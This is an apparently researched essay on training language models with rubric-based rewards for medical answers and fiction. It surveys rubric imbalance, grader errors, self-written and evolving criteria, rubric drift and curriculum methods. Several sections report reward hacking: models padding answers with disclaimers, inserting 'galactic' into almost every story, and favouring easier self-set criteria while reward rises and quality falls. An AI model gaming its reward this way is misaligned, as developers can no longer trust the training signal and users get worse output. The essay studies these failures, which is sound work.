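A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly list things to include. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also increased.

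The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are among the easiest things for a model to add, and the judges' safety rating still fell slightly.

The lighthouse rubric is similarly lopsided. Three of its criteria reward including something in the story, and they carry seven of the eight points. The only criterion that restricts the writer is the length limit, which carries the remaining point.

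Using a stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

The second set of judges, though called rubric-free, had a fixed rubric of sorts. Their instructions were to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. This worked against the kind of answer that training had produced, so judges with a plainer instruction might have scored the trained model higher.

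The result was also weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner both with and without it, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This is consistent with a shortage of negative criteria causing the problem. But Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they trained each version only once, so some differences between runs could be chance.

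### A warning sign from the writer's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how far the writer has absorbed the criteria, and works as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the writer's instructions and sample ten answers to a prompt.
2. Calculate how probable the writer finds each answer with the rubric in view.
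3. Calculate how probable it finds the same answer with only the prompt.
4. Subtract, and average over answers and prompts.

gap = average log-probability per token with the prompt only − average log-probability per token with the prompt and rubric

If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means the writer already does what it would do if it were given the criteria.

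The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, the gap and the score both peaked partway through training, at most 100 steps apart. The training reward kept rising to the end, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric. After training with the weak grader, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. So the model could satisfy most of the criteria from the start, but it had to learn to do so without being given them.

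This check can detect only grader errors. It measures the gap between the writer and a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, as if the run were succeeding, but judges without the rubric liked its answers less.

A closing gap might be harder to interpret for stories. The lighthouse prompt doesn't indicate that the rubric rewards naming the sender, so a writer without the rubric can't know that criterion for a particular story. It can only learn that such rubrics usually reward a resolved ending. A closing gap would then mean that the writer had picked up the rubric author's general habits, good or bad.

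### When creativity is on the list

Adding the missing quality to the rubric doesn't always solve the problem. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) found this with argumentative essays in Korean. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six school students' essays and 24 essays by four models, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Two of the criteria, worth 20 points together, were for creativity.

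The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4. Spelling and an appropriately formal register accounted for 44.7% of the difference. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70.

The students did better on the criteria that are harder to define. They averaged 4.4 out of 10 for creative content, compared with 0.6 to 2.8 for the models, and 3.9 out of 5 for natural Korean phrasing, compared with 2.2 to 3.1. For creative expression, they tied with the best model at 1.4 out of 10. The rubric rewarded these qualities, but the points for correct form outweighed them.

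Six student essays is a very small sample, and the three readers agreed poorly on creativity and natural phrasing. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the students'. The readers had also helped design the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models. They guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, so they may have given an essay a lower creativity score because they suspected a model had written it. Park and Han don't extend the findings to creative writing.

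The imbalance would also have a different effect in training than in a one-off comparison. If every draft has perfect spelling, that criterion drops out of a GRPO update, so the model would learn only from the criteria on which drafts differ. In this rubric those would include creativity, which has the least reliable scores. Even three readers with the same training disagreed about it.

### What has been seen in fiction

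When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories using a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not consistently improve. They attribute this partly to the writing model exploiting the grader's biases. That may be right, but the same result would occur if the grader were accurate and the rubric left out what makes stories good.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a different kind of reward, a reward model that had learned from human preferences between stories, to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on story prompts. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

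A per-prompt rubric might have prevented this collapse, since most criteria about lighthouses wouldn't call for a galaxy. But a story can still include a galaxy and meet every criterion if none of them forbids it. Baldo and colleagues make the general point that a rubric rewards only what its authors thought, or were prompted, to write down.

Graders can also misjudge literary prose even when no model has been trained to exploit them. According to an AFP report in The News, Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, gave GPT models a plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain and increasingly far-fetched variations of it, and asked them to rate the literary quality out of 10. The models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on, as The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) also reports. Heilig asked for an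 overall rating, so this shows a bias in the models' taste rather than an error in applying a criterion, but a grader with that bias would still be a poor choice for deciding whether "the prose is vivid".

The rest of this argument is inferred from other kinds of text. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders accepted half-met criteria and loose matches in medical and scientific answers. Both graders made these errors in both fields, so the errors are likely in stories too. The same judges reversed their preference when they no longer had the rubric, but this result also comes from factual answers, where greater length adds errors as well as tedium. The lighthouse endings show that a rubric can rank stories in the wrong order, but they don't show how often real rubrics do.

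A much stronger grader could mark the late drafts of Motwani and colleagues' stories on the same rubric, which could help to settle which failure is more common. If the scores dropped sharply, the original grader had been making errors that the writer exploited. If they stayed about the same and readers still saw no improvement, the fault would be in the rubric, and a better grader would not fix it.

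## What happens when one model writes both the criteria and the text

When a rubric leaves out something that matters, the model in training is an obvious candidate to write a better one. It can look for differences between the drafts it has just produced, and it may get better at writing criteria as it gets better at writing stories. The danger is that it would also be setting the standard for its own work.

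### Who can change what

In the simplest arrangement, a frozen copy of the starting model writes the criteria once, rather than the model in training, as in the methods of Kwan and colleagues and of Huang, Chou and colleagues. If a frozen copy also does the grading, a given story would earn the same marks at the end of training as at the start. The model in training can still learn to game the fixed criteria, and shared blind spots remain. If the starting model doesn't identify ending a story with the keeper gazing at the horizon as a flaw, neither its criteria nor its grading will penalize such endings, and the model in training will keep producing them.

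Other methods use one set of weights for both jobs. The model writes stories under one instruction and criteria under another, and training updates it on both. The wording of the criteria can drift even if training never rewards them, because every update to the storytelling changes the weights that also produce the criteria. The grading stays fixed as long as a separate frozen model does it. If the model in training also graded, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, the grading could drift too. A story that got credit at step 100 for changing the keeper's decision might not get it at step 500.

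A model can also write the criteria and the story in a single output. Two drafts for the same prompt then have different criteria, so one draft may score higher just because its criteria were easier to meet.

### What each reward teaches the rubric author

Suppose the model writes four drafts of the lighthouse story and then a rubric, and training rewards the rubric with the drafts' average score. If the only criterion is "a letter arrives" and all four drafts meet it, the rubric earns the maximum reward. The drafts' equal scores then provide no signal for improving the stories, although both reward curves look excellent. When the model writes the criteria and the story in a single output, it can raise its reward even more directly, because writing easier criteria takes less skill than writing a better story.

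Rewarding the author for separating the drafts removes this shortcut, but the reward then depends on how many drafts meet a criterion and not on which ones do. If a share p of the drafts meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the marks is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when exactly half the drafts meet it. If two of the four drafts are in the first person and two are in the third, "The story is in the first person" and "The story is in the third person" would both earn the highest possible reward.

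A criterion and its opposite always separate the drafts equally well, so a reward for separation doesn't show which drafts are better. For example, a criterion that favors the first person could push every story into the first person, even if that made them no better. Once every draft met that criterion, the model would need to write a new one based on any of the many other differences between stories, such as the tense, the weather or a character's name.

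The reward for writing criteria needs some evidence of which drafts are better. In maths, this can come from the correct answer: RLCER rewards criteria that correlate with correct final answers, according to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Kawabata and Sugawara used preference labels. A model that writes its own rubric for a story can use neither, which leaves weaker evidence, such as whether several rubrics agree or whether a draft came later in training.

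A criterion can favour the better drafts and still be bad. The better two drafts might both happen to include a dog, and "the story includes a dog" would then separate them perfectly from the others. The reward for writing criteria therefore also needs a check that each criterion follows from the prompt. Training shouldn't update the model that does this check, or its standards could slip along with those of the model writing the criteria. Smaller reward terms have to keep the list short and readable for the grader. It also helps to base part of the reward for the text on fixed criteria, so that bad new criteria can't determine all of it.

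### EvoRubric

Guan and colleagues' method has all of these parts. They train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, training goes through five steps:

1. The model writes eight drafts.
2. The same model reads the prompt, the drafts and the existing criteria, and writes four separate sets of new criteria. Each set has up to ten, worth between −10 and +10 points.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each criterion.
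4. A frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, marks all eight drafts on the accepted criteria.
5. The drafts and the rubric sets get separate rewards and separate advantages, and a single update changes the shared weights.

The existing criteria come from a base list and a memory. The starting model writes the base list of two to eight criteria before training, and this list never changes. The memory holds up to ten criteria from earlier visits to the same prompt. After each visit, only criteria from the rubric set that agrees best with the other three can be added to the memory. Criteria that every draft now satisfies are removed, and if more than ten remain, the oldest are removed too.

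The author's reward is the sum of these terms:

| Term | How to calculate it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Correlation between this set's scores for the drafts and the average scores from the other sets, with negative values counted as 0, times the share of criteria accepted | Preferences that only one set has |
| Validity | Share of proposed criteria that the verifier accepts | Demands the prompt doesn't support |
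| Discrimination | Share of accepted criteria on which the drafts differ, times the share accepted | Criteria that every draft meets |
| Number | Minus 0.1 for each criterion beyond ten, up to 1 | Long lists |
| Length | Minus a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 at 8,192 | Long-winded criteria |
| Equal points | Minus up to 0.5 when more than 60% of the criteria are worth the same number of points | Treating everything as equally important |
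| Format | −2 for output the program can't read | Broken output |

Suppose the author proposes five criteria for the lighthouse story. The verifier accepts four, the drafts differ on three of those, and the correlation with the other sets is 0.5. Validity is 0.8, discrimination is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With no penalties, the reward is 1.8 out of 3.

The reward terms don't always match the author's instructions. The instructions call for an empty list when the existing criteria are good enough, but an empty list earns 0, while a new criterion that every draft already meets earns 1 if the verifier accepts it. The reward therefore favours adding a criterion even when none is needed.

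The agreement term is the only one that favours one draft over another, and it works like a vote among four samples from the same model. It should filter out arbitrary preferences, since one set may favour the first person and another the third, but it can't filter out a preference that all four sets share. If three sets reward a named sender and one rewards the keeper's uncertainty, the fourth set loses its agreement term and can't enter the memory. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

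The verifier's instructions for writing tasks require it to reject rigid constraints the user didn't ask for, so it has good reason to reject "the ending reveals who sent the letter". A strict verifier could even reject "the letter changes a decision the keeper makes", because the user didn't ask for that either. The verifier must also reject generic advice and subjective judgements of style, such as "beautiful prose". This keeps out vague criteria, but it also means that a story's prose counts only if the author can describe it in objectively checkable terms.

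The writer's reward has two main parts, each between −1 and 1. One comes from the base list, and the other comes half from the memory and half from the new sets, with a penalty for very long drafts. The base list keeps its full influence however far the new criteria drift, whether its own criteria are good or bad. If it contains the ending criterion, training will reward named senders throughout.

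### Creative writing scores

For writing, Guan and colleagues trained on 3,000 prompts from the LongWriter-Zero dataset and tested on the EQ-Bench creative writing benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The figures are averages with standard deviations over three training runs, or over three rounds of sampling for the untrained model.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
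|---|---|---|
| None | 41.05 ± 0.27 | 52.22 ± 0.24 |
| Fixed criteria written by the starting model | 41.78 ± 1.08 | 56.59 ± 0.90 |
| Changing criteria from a separate, untrained author of the same size | 42.36 ± 1.27 | 56.38 ± 1.35 |
| EvoRubric | 45.91 ± 1.34 | 58.88 ± 1.52 |

For the smaller model, fixed self-written criteria gained less than a point, which is within the spread between runs, while EvoRubric gained almost five. For the larger model, fixed criteria gained 4.4 points and EvoRubric added another 2.3, though that lead is not very secure with only three runs. Fixed criteria may have helped the larger model more because a 14-billion-parameter model writes good enough criteria from the start, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

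At both model sizes, criteria that changed during training did about as well as fixed ones when the model that wrote them wasn't trained, so changing the criteria doesn't seem to help much by itself. On *WritingBench*, EvoRubric scored 67.6 with the smaller model, compared with 65.1 for fixed criteria and 61.0 for the untrained model.

These are some of the most direct results for creative writing with self-written criteria, but the method relies on an outside model, much larger than the writer, to judge whether each story meets each criterion. A model grading its own stories might not get the same gains. Another language model gave the final scores, and no human readers compared the stories.

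### What went wrong with the criteria in medicine

Guan and colleagues removed the parts of EvoRubric one at a time, but only in medicine and only with the smaller model. The full method scored 45.1 on HealthBench. Without any reward for writing criteria, it scored 41.6, although the criteria could still change through the shared weights. Without the discrimination term, it scored 38.9, the same as with fixed criteria. It scored 40.8 without the agreement term and 42.3 without the memory.

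The model trained without the verifier still scored 43.1 on HealthBench. But on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, it scored 47.8, lower than the untrained model's 49.3. A developer who looked only at HealthBench might have concluded that the verifier was unnecessary.

Three people with experience with medical rubrics then read the criteria stored in memory for 20 medical prompts after each of the four passes through the training data. They counted a criterion as invalid if, for example, it conflicted with medical facts, repeated a base criterion or rewarded length for its own sake.

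| Criteria in memory, 8 billion parameters | After the first pass | After the fourth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, with the verifier | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Invalid, without the verifier | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Effective diversity, with the verifier | 89.2% | 75.2% |

Effective diversity is the share of stored criteria that are valid, different from each other and not already on the base list. It fell by 14 points during training, but the share of invalid criteria rose by only four. The other ten points must come from the model writing more valid criteria that repeated each other or the base list.

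The criteria got worse during training, which is called rubric drift. This happened even with a verifier, though much more slowly than without one. The verifier agreed with the human readers on only 78.5% of its decisions, so some bad criteria were bound to get through and stay in memory.

In medicine, a reader can check a bad criterion against a guideline. Creative writing has no such guideline, so if a rubric for lighthouse stories began to require that every keeper have a tragic past, readers couldn't settle whether that was an error or a matter of taste. Guan and colleagues didn't audit the criteria from their writing runs, so their results don't show how many were bad.

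Despite the drift, EvoRubric's answers did well in a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts. The same three people preferred them on 48% of the prompts, and preferred the answers of a model whose criteria came from GPT-4.1 on 38%. EvoRubric's advantage was clearest on conciseness and relevance, the qualities that declined most in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training.

### Criteria that contain the answer

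Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, take their evidence of quality from time. Their model, also Qwen3-8B, spends 50 steps learning to write answers and then 50 steps learning to write criteria. To train the author, they pair a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and assume that the newer one is better. The author sees only the prompt, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores both answers using its criteria:

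author's reward = 0.7 × (score of newer answer − score of older answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has a valid format, otherwise 0)

Training changed the criteria a great deal. For a prompt asking for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer uses a suitable method. The trained model put 80% of the weight on a single criterion, that the answer is 144. A weak judge can check for that number even if it can't follow an optimisation proof.

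*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* introduces a method called RACE and repeats EvoLM's training, with much weaker changes. In the table, a "label" is a criterion of at most 40 characters, such as "Flow and Coherence". The last column gives the share of criteria that contain a specific expected value.

| Rubric author | Criteria per rubric | Average length (characters) | Labels | Expected values |
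|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, measured by Li and colleagues | 5.0 | 57 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, main instruction | 3.0 | 112 | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| EvoLM, alternative instruction | 11.4 | 73 | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| EvoLM, repeated for *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* | 5.2 | 60 | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| RACE, early in training | 5.5 | 57 | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| RACE, at the end | 5.0 | 63 | 9.9% | 18.0% |

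The criteria became fewer and longer in only one version of EvoLM. With the alternative instruction, the number of criteria rose from 4.9 to 11.4 during training. Across versions, the criteria shifted from labels towards things a judge can check without much interpretation.

This change is mostly an improvement for questions with an answer, but less clearly one for writing. One of Li and colleagues' prompts asks for an article from the perspective of an Austrian Muslim woman, with three named sections and a set number of placeholders for anecdotes and quotes. Early in training, "coherence and flow" carried 20% of the weight. By the end, no criterion mentioned either, and 60% of the weight was on having the right sections and placeholders. In another prompt, a user who feels constant dread asks for help understanding it. The weight on empathetic language fell from 30% to 10%, while the weight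 on a criterion about coping strategies, with examples to look for, rose to 60%.

The lighthouse prompt gives such a model little to base criteria on. It could write criteria about the word limit and whether the letter was meant for the predecessor. Or it could make up an expected answer, such as "the letter is from Edith, the predecessor's wife". A small judge could check that very easily, and it would separate the drafts well, but it would be an even more rigid version of the ending criterion. Li and colleagues say their method's effect on purely subjective criteria is less clear, and the article is the closest they come to a story.

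EvoLM's scores give some reason for concern. Over 12 benchmarks, the model trained with EvoLM averaged 69.3%, compared with 67.5% for one trained on criteria written by a model that had not been trained to write them. Two coding tests account for the whole lead. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the 12, the EvoLM model scored 42.2% and the other model scored 45.9%.

Treating newer drafts as better than older ones also creates a loop that can reinforce early mistakes. Suppose the first lighthouse rubric mistakenly rewards naming the sender. After 60 steps, most drafts name Edith, while the older drafts they are paired with don't. A criterion that asks for the sender's name now scores the newer draft higher, so training rewards the rubric's author for writing that criterion again.

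Shan and Shao interpret EvoLM's pairs of older and newer answers as observations in something close to Bayesian updating, but this is only useful if the newer answer is usually better. That is probably true for maths, but Motwani and colleagues' training with a fixed rubric suggests that newer stories aren't reliably better.

### Rewriting criteria when they stop working

EvoLM switches between its two jobs on a fixed schedule, while RACE switches when its criteria seem to have stopped distinguishing between answers. If the answers to a prompt get nearly identical scores, RACE checks whether the answers are nearly identical too. If they are, it leaves that prompt out of the update. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the prompt for training the rubric writer. That training begins once enough prompts have uniformly high scores, and ends when the rubric writer stops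 improving.

This reduced saturation but did not eliminate it. In the repeat of EvoLM's training, the share of prompts on which every answer got the same score was between 27% and 32% for most of training and then jumped to 44%. With RACE, it stayed close to 24.5%. In 95.5% of these cases, every answer had scored at least 0.8, so the criteria had become too easy. The average spread of scores still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, which means the criteria were losing their ability to separate answers slightly faster than the author could replace them.

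RACE's evidence of quality is weaker than EvoLM's. For each stored prompt, it takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards the model that writes the criteria for widening the gap in the same direction. But RACE stored the prompt because the old rubric barely separated its answers. If the old rubric gave the ambiguous lighthouse story 0.80 and the tidy one 0.83, training would reward the model for turning a difference of 0.03 into a large one, which might sharpen a sound judgement or magnify noise.

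RACE averaged 73.0% on eight tests of maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. None of the tests involved writing.

### Criteria and text in one pass

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, have the model write its criteria at the start of its answer, in place of ordinary reasoning. The answer then follows from the list, much as an essay follows from a plan. Each criterion is either a hard rule, with a weight of 2, or a principle, with a weight of 1. A separately trained 8-billion-parameter verifier checks the answer, and the reward has three parts:

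reward = 0.3 × (score on the rubric supplied with the training data) + 0.5 × (score on the model's own rubric) + 0.2 × (format score)

Before this, the model learned the format from 5,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its criteria owe something to a stronger model.

On three tests of instruction following, the method averaged 57.88, which is 3.87 points more than a model that reasoned in the ordinary way and trained on the supplied rubrics. The gain doesn't come from self-written criteria alone, since the reward also used the supplied ones. Yu and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and also measured how well a judge could choose between answers with the model's criteria:

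| Training | Instruction following | Judge's accuracy with the model's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini examples only | 53.22 | 71.74% |
| Plus reward from the supplied rubric | 56.81 | 74.55% |
| Plus reward from the model's own rubric | 57.17 | 68.13% |
| Plus both rewards | 57.88 | 73.63% |

When only the model's own rubric counted, the model followed instructions better, but its criteria distinguished good answers from bad ones less well. The model also got better at meeting its own criteria, with its score on them rising from 60 to 75 on one of the tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that these criteria work as cues for the model's own writing rather than as a general standard.

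Someone who only wants a good lighthouse story might not need a plan that is also a fair way to judge other people's lighthouse stories. But the reward compares drafts, and each draft has its own plan. One plan might say "the reader can tell she has decided to answer, though the story never says so", and another might say "she decides to answer". The first is harder to carry out and harder for a verifier to confirm, so training will tend to favour the second.

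Yu and colleagues gave the highest format score to lists of exactly ten criteria, and zero to lists of five or fewer, to keep the model from writing only a few trivial criteria. This discourages short lists, but ten trivial criteria would still earn the full format score. Their best results came after about 90 training steps, which gave the model little time to start writing trivial criteria. They leave open whether the method would work for creative writing.

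### How to tell drift from progress

A rubric should change if the writing improves, so change alone isn't drift. The label and character counts in the table above show that the wording changed, but not whether the standard did. Shan and Shao attribute semantic drift to rubrics being written in ordinary language, and say earlier work neglected the problem.

A direct test would score the same 50 lighthouse stories with criteria from the start, middle and end of training, using the same frozen grader each time. If the ranking changed, the criteria would be rewarding different qualities. A test for drift in the marking would keep the criteria fixed and use graders from different points in training. Human readers would also have to rank the stories. The criteria would have improved if the later rankings were closer to the readers', and drifted if they were further away.

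Li and colleagues did something similar for medical and scientific questions. They took answers from other models, ranked pairs of them with rubrics written by experts, and checked how often different criteria led a small judge to the same ranking. On the medical questions, the judge matched the experts' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs with EvoLM's criteria and 53.0% with the untrained model's. On the scientific questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%. Training brought the criteria closer to the experts', but only slightly, given that guessing would match on about 50% of pairs.

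Neither Li and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues report a test like this on stories, and RACE's evaluation doesn't include one either. EvoRubric's higher creative writing scores could come from better criteria or from criteria that drifted towards the kind of text a language model rates highly.

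## Ways to keep the reward tied to good writing

A criterion can improve a model's writing early in training and harm it later. Motwani and colleagues found that a model trained on a fixed rubric kept earning more reward without writing consistently better stories. To find when a criterion stops helping, they trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Each model kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of its stories rose for only about 100 steps and then declined.

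Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, changes the target at about that point. Of the remedies in this section, it has the strongest evidence on fiction, because human readers judged the stories. Other developers repair the rubric before training, leave out parts of it at random, or change how its scores are combined. They have tested these ideas mostly in medicine and science.

### Adding a criterion every 100 steps

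Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the drafts in pairs on each criterion, and a draft's win rate is its reward for that criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally:

reward = ½ × (win rate on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average win rate on the older criteria)

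At step 250, for example, the newest criterion is character depth, and the older ones are plot coherence and how well the story follows the prompt. Suppose a lighthouse story wins six of its seven comparisons on character, three on following the prompt and two on plot. Character gets half the weight and the two older criteria share the other half, so the reward is ½ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.36, or about 0.61. The large weight on character lets the writer learn the new criterion quickly, while the older criteria keep it from losing plot coherence.

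The list goes from basic requirements to style. Tension, showing rather than telling, emotion, theme and pacing come in the middle, and the last criteria cover atmosphere, dialogue, openings and endings, voice and originality.

Motwani and colleagues wrote all 13 criteria by hand and used the same list for every prompt, so their work does not test model-written or prompt-specific rubrics.

Some of their criteria would help with the lighthouse story. Under the theme criterion, a story should avoid a moralising conclusion, and under the originality criterion, it should leave the reader curious. Both favour the quiet ending over the explicit one. "Show, don't tell" is more doubtful because it could strengthen the habits that Russell and colleagues found in model stories.

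### Why a model's own comparisons could improve it

The method depends on the generation–verification gap, so Motwani and colleagues tested for that gap before training. The model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the picks with single drafts. The picks won more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and their win rate rose with N. The win rate was also higher for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

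For two drafts, they show that the gap is a product of two quantities:

gap = (average difference in quality between two drafts) × (the judge's skill above chance)

The judge's skill is its probability of picking the better draft minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If the two drafts always differ by one point out of 10 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, its picks are on average 1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.2 points better than random picks.

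The gap becomes negative if the writer learns to produce stories that fool the judge, because the judge then picks the worse draft more than half the time.

Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small, idealised training step raises average quality in proportion to this gap. The proof requires the gap to be positive for the writer at that step. Their test of the gap used drafts from the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the frozen judge can still rank the stories the writer produces after 1,000 steps.

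A separate argument for comparing drafts on one criterion at a time is that an overall verdict gives less information about each criterion. If the verdict combines K equally important criteria, it gives only about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a direct comparison would, at least when the drafts are closely matched. With 13 criteria, that is about 1/169.

This argument explains why a writer might learn character depth faster from comparisons of character, but it doesn't show that combining 13 separate verdicts gives a better judgement of the whole story. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments in medicine and science, one overall rating worked better than separate marks.

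### What readers and judges preferred

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 1,300 steps on 200 prompts. The model had written the prompts itself by reading short stories and working out what request might have produced each story.

Three annotators with professional creative writing experience then compared the trained model's stories with the untrained model's. Each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Their preference was weakest on coherence, where they chose the trained model's story 61.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Motwani and colleagues found no significant preference for longer stories.

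The annotators' judgments are much better evidence than a language model's score, but they don't show that the curriculum was better than ordinary rubric training, because the annotators never read stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric. The claim that it was better depends on language-model judges.

FictionBench is a set of story prompts on which GPT-5.2 compares two models' stories. The trained model beat the untrained one in 73.9% of comparisons, while the model trained with absolute scores on the full list did so in 57.5%. The method also narrowed the gap between a small model and a larger one. Qwen3-4B beat the 8-billion-parameter model in its family in 12.1% of comparisons before training and 40.0% afterwards.

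Judges differed more on Creative Writing v3, another benchmark. The trained model beat the untrained one in 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude instead marked stories individually against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one (40.0 vs. 40.8).

Larger models benefited more. The win rate against the untrained model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, as one would expect if larger models are better at recognising good stories.

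Training with the curriculum also kept the writing more varied than training with the fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. The final entropy was 93% of its starting value with the curriculum and 73% with the fixed rubric. Phrase repetition fell below the untrained model's level with the curriculum and rose above it with the fixed rubric. Some fixed-rubric stories also had stray symbols in the middle of sentences.

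### Comparisons or curriculum?

Motwani and colleagues also trained models with only some parts of the method. The win rates below are against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Absolute scores, some criteria left out at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Absolute scores, with the curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% |
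| Pairwise comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Pairwise comparisons, with the curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Pairwise comparison accounted for most of the improvement on FictionBench, raising the win rate by 12 points without any curriculum. The curriculum didn't help when the judge gave absolute scores. Adding it to pairwise comparison raised the win rate by another four points, but that difference could easily be chance, because each FictionBench evaluation has only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judges seven times each.

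The evidence for the curriculum is stronger on other measures. Without it, pairwise training reduced entropy to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps. The full method also got a higher Elo rating on Creative Writing v3 (1,577 compared with 1,195), based on comparisons with other models' stories.

The criteria were ordered to resemble a course in writing, but random orders did at least as well on FictionBench, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the order. But on Creative Writing v3 the same three orders scored 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, so one of them barely beat the untrained model. Either the order matters more than they suggest or the benchmark is too noisy to measure its effect.

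Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting version is a common protection against reward hacking. Here the penalty reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, so it also prevented the improvement.

The method's drawback is the number of comparisons, which reaches 364 per prompt once all 13 criteria are in use. For larger groups of drafts, Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments, which need fewer comparisons because each draft is compared with only some of the others.

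### A shared list against criteria for each prompt

On HealthBench, the method did slightly better than training on the benchmark's own criteria for each conversation. Its lead was much larger on a subset with criteria that several physicians had validated, where it improved on the untrained model by 25.4%, compared with 10.5% for training on the benchmark's criteria.

The training method explains this lead better than the list does. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a fixed rubric without the curriculum or pairwise comparison, the gains were 8.3% on the full benchmark and 7.5% on the subset, less than with the criteria for each conversation. They had also taken some of the list's 13 medical criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians had written for that test.

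The curriculum mattered more in medicine than in fiction. With absolute scores, it gained 13.4% on the full benchmark and 23.9% on the subset, nearly as much as the whole method. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to medical criteria being easier to check. A judge can reliably tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so comparing answers adds little. Scoring a plot's clarity consistently is much harder.

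They didn't try per-prompt criteria for stories. Pairwise comparison would work with such criteria unchanged. If a criterion were "the letter changes a decision the keeper makes," the judge could pick the draft in which the letter matters more. A curriculum would be harder to adapt because that criterion applies to one prompt out of 200, so a hundred training steps would give the writer little practice at it. Developers could instead sort each prompt's criteria from basic to subtle and move every prompt to its next criterion at the same time.

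The shared list can't require the lighthouse story to name the sender, which is an advantage. Its weakness is that it covers the mistaken delivery only through the general criterion about following the prompt.

### Looking for loopholes before training

A developer can also test a rubric by trying to cheat it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method called RubricArmor that does this before training begins:

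1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. A grader checks that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the flaw is real and makes the response much worse.
3. If both agree, a repairer revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. A reviewer accepts the new rubric only if the bad response now loses marks and the other valid criteria are still there.

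The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row bring no change. The attacker and repairer both have a record of earlier attacks, so that a new repair doesn't undo an old one.

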